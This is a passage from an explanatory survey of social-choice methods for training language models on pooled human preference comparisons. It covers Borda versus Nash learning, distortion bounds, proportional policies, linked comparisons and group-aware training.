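Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a reward to majority-vote labels produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so blue now gets the highest reward.

A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, for any sampler that draws every response. Majority labels therefore remove the disagreement between the two methods whenever there is a Condorcet winner, but not in a three-way cycle. Each response in the cycle beats one rival, so the Copeland scores are tied under uniform sampling, and small random differences in training can decide which response gets the highest reward.

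The result also depends on the size of the panel. Three-person votes turn a 60% majority into a 64.8% win rate. This is still below the two thirds that blue needs under uniform sampling, so red keeps the highest reward. With five annotators, the win rate rises to 68.3% and blue overtakes red.

### Experiments with a small language model

In the colour experiment from the first section, Maura-Rivero and colleagues generated 2,048 synthetic comparisons, each by drawing two different colours uniformly at random and recording the choice of a person drawn from the population. They trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B on these comparisons by self-play. They also fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and trained another copy with PPO to maximise that reward. They then repeated both procedures for two more populations.

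| Population | Policy trained on the reward | Policy trained by self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| Two rank red, blue; three rank blue, red | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| One each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

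The first two populations differ only in whether green is available. Adding green changes the reward-trained policy from blue to red, although nobody's preference between red and blue has changed. The self-play policy still chooses blue because blue remains the Condorcet winner. An extra response can also change the equilibrium if it creates a cycle, as in the earlier three-voter example.

In the third population, all Borda scores are equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute the choice of green to randomness in training and expect that another run could lead to a different colour.

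These results match the theory closely, but the conditions were favourable. The experiment used one prompt and a few one-word answers, and uniform sampling gave hundreds of comparisons for every pair. The experiment does not show how often the two methods would choose different answers to ordinary prompts, where the pool has perhaps one comparison per prompt and the reward model has to generalise.

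### How much average utility each method can lose

Gölz and colleagues compare the methods by their *distortion*. They divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces, and take the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

In their model, introduced earlier, each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by β. The bounds below assume a single prompt, unlimited annotators drawn from the population, and no penalty. For Nash learning, the distortion is exactly

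D = (β/2)·(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

and for a Bradley–Terry reward it is at most D².

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for a Bradley–Terry reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The upper bound on the reward's distortion may be higher than necessary. But with three or more responses, the reward's distortion is always above that of Nash learning, and for large β it is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. Both guarantees weaken as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

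For example, suppose β = 5, and 20% of people value response *a* at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80% value *a* at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group picks *a* over any other response 99.3% of the time and the second does so 37.8% of the time, so *a* wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for every other response. A slight change in the group sizes makes all the comparisons exact ties, so a method that uses only win rates cannot distinguish *a* from the rest. If there are many responses, it will probably choose one whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower. This is why no method can have a distortion below D when each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses.

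Nash learning attains this limit because its equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that a policy can win half its comparisons against another only if its average utility is at least 1/D of the other's. The proof for the Borda winner has to use the average sampled response as an intermediate step, so the factor D enters twice.

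The gap widens when the policy must stay close to a reference policy. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy within the allowed distance. The distortion of a Bradley–Terry reward can grow exponentially with β, because the sampler and the reference policy may favour different responses. In the example that shows this, almost every comparison involves a response c that the reference policy rarely produces. The policy can effectively choose only between a and b, but their rewards mostly reflect how each does against c. If the project can choose pairs in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit at any β.

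These are worst cases, and average utility doesn't measure how satisfaction is divided between groups. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how the reward performs with a penalty when the sampler and the reference policy are the same, a natural arrangement in practice. Haghtalab and other colleagues have since written a follow-up, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (2026).

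### The case for Borda

Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the choice of red counterintuitive because a majority ranks blue first. But red is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda rewards broad acceptability and tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to.

Under uniform sampling, this can be justified in terms of utility, because the Borda winner has the highest average utility when each person's utilities are evenly spaced. If everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0, red has an average utility of 0.7, blue 0.6 and green 0.2. But if the blue group values red at only 0.1, red's average falls to 0.46 and blue becomes the better choice. The comparisons are the same in both cases if people always pick the response they like better.

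A Borda count can also favour a compromise that loses under majority rule. In the earlier example with a balanced response d, 51% of people rank a first, 49% rank b or c first, and everyone ranks d second. The equilibrium always plays a. If half of the 49% rank a third and half rank it last, d beats a random rival 67% of the time and a does so 59% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward favours d.

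The sampler can distort these judgments only to a limited extent. The average Borda score, weighted by the sampler, is always one half. A response that loses to every other by a majority scores below one half, so it can never come first. A Condorcet winner always scores above one half.

Critics have long objected that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. It also doesn't protect a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training the chatbot on a reward fitted to their choices makes it mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and harms a few considerably. If the only choice is whether to mention the grants, the equilibrium also selects the option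 the majority prefers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the colour example, the 60% who favour blue could claim to prefer green to red. Among five people, red's wins would fall from 7 to 4 and green's would rise from 2 to 5, so blue would come first with 6. Under Nash learning they would have no reason to lie, because the equilibrium is already blue.

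## Methods that use or recover information about groups

Nash learning and the Bradley–Terry reward both use pooled comparisons that no longer show who made them. Some newer methods try to infer from the same pool how many people could favour each response. Others collect slightly more information from each person, such as a second answer linked to the first. Still others record people's group memberships and give different groups different responses.

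### Bounds on how many people favour a response

The pooled probabilities usually don't determine how many people have each response as their favourite, but they do limit the number. Kim and colleagues start from the fact that someone whose favourite is y picks y over every rival. If only 40% of people prefer y to some particular rival, then y can be the favourite of at most 40%. The share of people who favour y therefore cannot exceed

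u(y) = min over rivals y' of P(y ≻ y').

Their algorithm plays each response with probability u(y)/S, where S is the sum of all the bounds.

In profile A, 60% of people rank a, b, c and 40% rank c, b, a. Response a wins 60% of comparisons against each rival, so its bound is 0.6. Response b wins 60% against c but 40% against a, so its bound is 0.4. Response c wins 40% against both, so its bound is also 0.4. The bounds sum to 1.4. Profile B and the ten-person electorate from the discussion of pooling have the same margins as profile A, so the algorithm gives all three populations the same policy.

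| Response | Bound | Policy | Favourites in profile A | Favourites in profile B | Favourites among the ten people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.6 | 3/7 (43%) | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| b | 0.4 | 2/7 (29%) | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| c | 0.4 | 2/7 (29%) | 40% | 40% | 10% |

The policy matches none of these populations exactly, but it gives every annotator's favourite response some probability, whereas the unpenalised equilibrium always plays a. The share of annotators who favour y is at most u(y), so the policy plays y with probability at least 1/S times that share. Here 1/S is 1/1.4, or 71%. Developers can compute S from the pool, so they know how strong this guarantee is.

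If the bounds sum to one, the policy is exactly proportional, because the shares also sum to one and none can exceed its bound. The bounds always sum to one when there are two responses. They also sum to one in the cyclic population from the first section, where they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the same as the shares of the population that favour a, b and c.

Exact proportionality is impossible from the pool alone, as noted earlier. With m responses, no algorithm can guarantee every response more than 2/m of its share, which is 20% when there are ten responses. This is because, if every pair splits 50–50, any policy must give some response a probability of 1/m or less, yet half the population may favour that response.

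Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer a to b, a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner never plays b, whereas a proportional rule must sometimes play it. Kim and colleagues offer a range of policies between the two, which multiply each bound u(y) by e^(κ·u(y)) before dividing by the total. For the margins in the table, κ = 10 raises the probability of a from 43% to 85%. As κ grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the largest bound. A Condorcet winner always has the largest bound, because it beats every rival by a majority and every other response loses to it. In a cycle, this policy still ends up playing a single response, while the equilibrium mixes.

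Using the bounds gives compromises more probability than random dictatorship does. In the earlier example, where 40%, 35% and 25% of people favour a, b and c and everyone ranks d second, d has a bound of 0.6. It gets 37.5% of the probability, more than any other response, although it is nobody's favourite. One weakness is that adding a rewording of one response can lower the probability of another. If people split evenly between a and b, each gets half. If a rewording of b that people like equally well is added, all three bounds are 0.5, so a's probability falls to one third.

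Groups also gain less from misreporting their preferences under this method. Suppose 5/12 of people favour y₁, 3/12 favour y₂ and 4/12 favour y₃, and each person is indifferent between the other two. The equilibrium always plays y₁. If the supporters of y₃ all claim to prefer y₂ to y₁, they create a cycle, and the equilibrium plays y₃ half the time. Under the proportional policy, the same lie raises the probability of y₃ only from 32% to 34%. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share w can never raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2.

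They tested the method on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, sampling 100,000 comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured each policy's win rate against a film chosen uniformly at random. They also measured its proportionality, defined as the lowest ratio, across films, between the probability the policy gives a film and the share of people who favour that film.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
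| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward maximisation | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional policy (κ = 0) | 59.9% | 0.49 |

A proportionality of 0 means that the policy never recommends at least one film that is somebody's favourite. Reward maximisation has a slightly higher win rate because a film's win rate against a uniform choice is its Borda score. The bounds averaged 0.19, so they summed to about 3.8 and guaranteed a proportionality of only 0.26, while the actual policy achieved almost twice that.

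The results with language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated annotators. Proportionality was 0.09 with their method and 0.00 with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. They then simulated two groups, 80% and 20% of the population, that wanted different kinds of answers to general instructions. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, proportionality was 0.14, against 0.13 for DPO. When they wanted different styles, it was 0.50, against 0.38 for DPO. The formula would be exactly proportional with two responses per prompt, so the trained model falls far short of it. Part of that gap may come from errors by the model that classified the answers. None of these language-model tests included a Nash method.

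This approach needs no new data, identifiers or group labels, but developers cannot name the population that the policy represents. The policy is a hedge across all the populations that are consistent with the pooled comparisons, and it protects only people's first choices.

### Sets of rewards that reproduce the disagreement

Developers can also train several reward models instead of one from the pooled comparisons alone. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern et al., 2025) proposes fitting a small set of weighted reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher matches the fraction of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer a to b, functions with 60% of the total weight score a higher. Developers can then train a policy on each function and choose one policy at random for each conversation,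 or show the user several answers.

The reward functions resemble a panel of imaginary annotators, who may differ from the real ones. Calibration preserves the amount of disagreement on each pair, but it doesn't show which opinions the same annotators hold. For the margins in the table above, a set of rewards with the rankings and weights of profile A is perfectly calibrated, and so is a set based on profile B. A random draw from the first set never plays b, while a draw from the second plays it 40% of the time.

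### Two linked answers from each person

Two answers from the same person show which opinions that person holds together, so developers can use them to distinguish profile A from profile B. With three responses, two answers per person are enough, because anyone who prefers x to y and y to z must rank them x, y, z. If a large random sample answers each combination of two pairs, developers can directly calculate the share of people who hold each ranking.

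With four responses, two answers per person are no longer enough to determine a profile, which has 23 free shares. The data give at most 21 numbers: six win rates and one joint frequency for each of the 15 ways to choose two of the six pairs. To recover the profile from these data, researchers have to assume some structure in people's preferences.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, describe each response by a list of numerical features. They prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences under these conditions:

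- A person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features. The person's weights are their *type*.
- Every type has the same overall length, so nobody has stronger preferences than anyone else across the board.
- Types vary continuously across the population, an assumption that the paper describes as removable with more technical care.
- Developers can find a prompt and two responses that differ in any desired combination of features.
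- People pick the response with the higher utility. The result also holds if they choose with Bradley–Terry randomness.

A small example shows why the second answer matters. In one population, half the people want long answers and half want short ones, and they care little about tone. In another, half want a warm tone and half a cold one, and they care little about length. Suppose we offer everyone two pairs:

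- a long, warm answer or a short, cold one
- a long, cold answer or a short, warm one

Both pairs split 50–50 in both populations, so the populations look identical in a pool that doesn't record which answers came from the same person. Linking each person's answers distinguishes them. In the population that cares about length, half the people choose the long answer both times. In the population that cares about tone, nobody does, because a person who wants warmth picks the long answer from one pair and the short answer from the other.

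A single comparison divides all possible types into two halves, and opposite types cancel out, as opposite rankings do in profiles A and B. Two linked comparisons show how many people are in the overlap of two halves, where opposite types no longer cancel.

Linked answers also help to tell lasting disagreement from guesses by people who have no preference, a problem that *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises. In the example, people who guess would choose the long answer both times 25% of the time, which matches neither population. Ge and colleagues show that a single question can be enough if it asks whether the person *strongly* prefers one response and developers can control how much the two responses differ.

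Halpern and colleagues report a similar result by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula with linear rewards. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person can identify the distribution of types, but one cannot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods based on this work that estimate hidden types while training a policy for each type.

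### What one comparison can and cannot show about average utility

Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is impossible when some people may feel more strongly than others, which fits the earlier point that identical win rates can come from different average rewards. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all types have the same length, so one group cannot care five times as much as another about everything. Their result does not apply when a minority may have much more at stake than the majority.

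Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to correct part of the error. Let Δ be a person's reward for y minus their reward for y', and let F be the Bradley–Terry curve, so that the person picks y with probability F(Δ). DPO in effect assumes that the pooled win rate is F(average Δ), which is wrong when people differ. A better approximation is

average of F(Δ) ≈ F(average Δ) + ½·F''(average Δ)·(variance of Δ),

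where F'' is the second derivative of F. Anonymous data cannot supply the variance, but a second comparison from the same person makes it possible to estimate it. In the earlier population where 70% prefer a by one point and 30% prefer b by five points, the average difference is −0.8 and the variance is 7.56. Response a wins 51% of comparisons. The uncorrected formula predicts 31% and the corrected one 62%, so the correction halves the error without removing it.

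Shirali and colleagues find a training loss that leads to the policy with the best average reward if every type of user labels every pair. However, this loss uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can make consistent use of the rest. To use all the data, developers would have to train and store separate reward models.

### Choosing the best of three

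Developers can learn which preferences go together without linking separate answers if each question offers three responses. The share who rank x first, y second and z third equals the share who prefer y to z minus the share who choose y as the best of the three, because everyone who prefers y to z either puts y first or ranks x above y. In profile A, 60% prefer b to c and nobody chooses b as the best, so 60% rank a, b, c. In profile B, 60% also prefer b to c, but 40% choose b as the best, so 20% rank a, b, c.

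*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any number of responses by assuming that people's utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution. It has an average utility for each response and a covariance for each pair, which measures whether people who like one response tend to like the other. If all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariances are. The paper proves that with three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise win rates, but only one fits the choices among all sets of three. For only one to fit, developers must fix the zero point and scale of the utilities, which no choice can reveal, and the utilities must have no exact linear relationship other than the one that fixing the zero point creates.

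Both kinds of data describe the annotators, but developers still have to choose a rule for turning that description into a policy. The data let them use random dictatorship, or a rule that lowers a response's score when people's utilities for it are very unequal. Developers can also check how many people a Nash equilibrium leaves without their favourite response. The data still cover only the people who answered, and recruitment determines their weights.

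The privacy risk is small. Two choices, each between two responses, have only four possible patterns, so they reveal much less about a person than a long history would, and the project can delete the code that links them afterwards. A best-of-three answer needs no code. The data requirement is a greater drawback because joint frequencies need larger samples than win rates, and the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of responses, reaching almost 500,000 for 1,000 responses. The main risk is that the estimated population may be wrong, even with unlimited data, if people's utilities are not linear in the chosen features or not normally distributed.

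### An equilibrium for every group at once

If developers know which groups each person belongs to, the model can respond differently to different people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. They aim to satisfy a version of the equilibrium condition within every group, so that no fixed lottery has a positive margin over the policy's output when averaged over the group's members.

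Developers could compute an equilibrium for each group if each person belonged to only one. But a user may be both a parent and over 50, and can receive only one response at a time. Treating every combination of groups as its own group would split the data too finely, since ten yes-or-no groups have up to 1,024 combinations.

The algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. Each person supplies one comparison and their group memberships. The algorithm draws a user's response from a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it shifts those lotteries towards the winning response and gives more weight to groups whose lotteries did better than the mixture. The final policy averages over all rounds of training.

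With T comparisons in total, a group that makes up a share p of the population has the following guarantee. With high probability, no fixed lottery has an average margin over the policy in that group of more than

8·√(R·H/(T·p)) + 8·R·H/(T·p).

For m responses, R is m − 1 if the algorithm helps choose the pairs and m(m − 1)/2 if it draws them at random. H grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra comparisons. Halving a group's size doubles the total number of comparisons required, and halving the permitted margin roughly quadruples it.

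The guarantee needs a lot of data. With four responses, six groups, 95% confidence and the algorithm helping to choose pairs, it takes about 1.9 million comparisons to ensure a margin of at most 0.1 in a group that is 10% of the population. (This also assumes the limit on distance from the reference policy that the experiments below used.)

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and measured the results on people left out of training. The six overlapping groups were the whole sample and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, which is the average utility the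 group would get from the fixed lottery that is best for it, divided by the average utility it received.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLHF with group memberships | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without group memberships | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning on the whole pool | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probability for every response | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With Nash learning, the worst-served group in the coffee study got about 78% of the utility that its best fixed lottery would have provided. Serving the four coffees at random gave 89%, and GLHF gave 93%. Both methods that ignored groups raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several subgroups.

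The theory does not explain these results. With about 3,000 comparisons, the formula permits a margin of 0.85 even for the whole sample, where the largest possible margin is 1. The simulated people also always chose the coffee they had rated higher, but the guarantee about utility requires some randomness in people's choices. When Brodkey and colleagues added some randomness, the figures for the coffees were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning. The tests were also limited because all policies had to stay close to a uniform choice, so none could always serve one coffee, and because the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data.

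GLHF represents each recorded group by its own average preferences instead of combining everyone into one electorate. Its benefits depend on how well the recorded groups reflect differences in preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer a and 40% prefer b. If the recorded groups match these two camps, everyone gets what they want. If every recorded group splits 60–40, the policy chooses a for everyone, as the ordinary equilibrium does. The method therefore doesn't protect a minority that the recorded groups fail to identify. It also raises the greatest privacy concerns of the methods discussed here, because developers need people's group memberships both during training and whenever the model answers.

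### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min training also uses groups, but trains the policy for the group that does worst. Kim and colleagues describe a version by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) that infers hidden groups from the comparisons, fits a reward to each and maximises the lowest average reward among the groups. Brodkey and colleagues discuss a related method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which uses group labels and minimises the largest training loss of any group.

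Group sizes have no effect on the max-min target. Suppose one group values a at 1 and b at 0, and the other group has the opposite values. The max-min policy plays each response half the time, whether the groups are 60% and 40% of the population or 99% and 1%. This protects small minorities, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups, because splitting off a tiny group with unusual tastes can change the policy for everyone.

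Brodkey and colleagues object that protecting the worst-off group can leave other groups with far less utility than they could have. If the best possible average utility is 0.5 for one group and 0.9 for another, giving both 0.5 satisfies a max-min rule. GLHF instead compares what each group gets with what it would get from the best fixed lottery for that group.

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Comparisons reveal differences between a person's rewards, not their absolute level. In the example with a and b, adding 10 to both rewards of the group that prefers b changes none of that group's choices, but the other group then always has the lower reward, so the max-min policy always plays a. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this ambiguity. Developers can rescale every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but they cannot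 determine from the comparisons whether this makes rewards comparable across groups.

Shirali and colleagues also argue that a single policy for everyone may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. If the groups are political camps and people prefer answers that agree with them, a policy that satisfies every group will give each camp answers that match its views.
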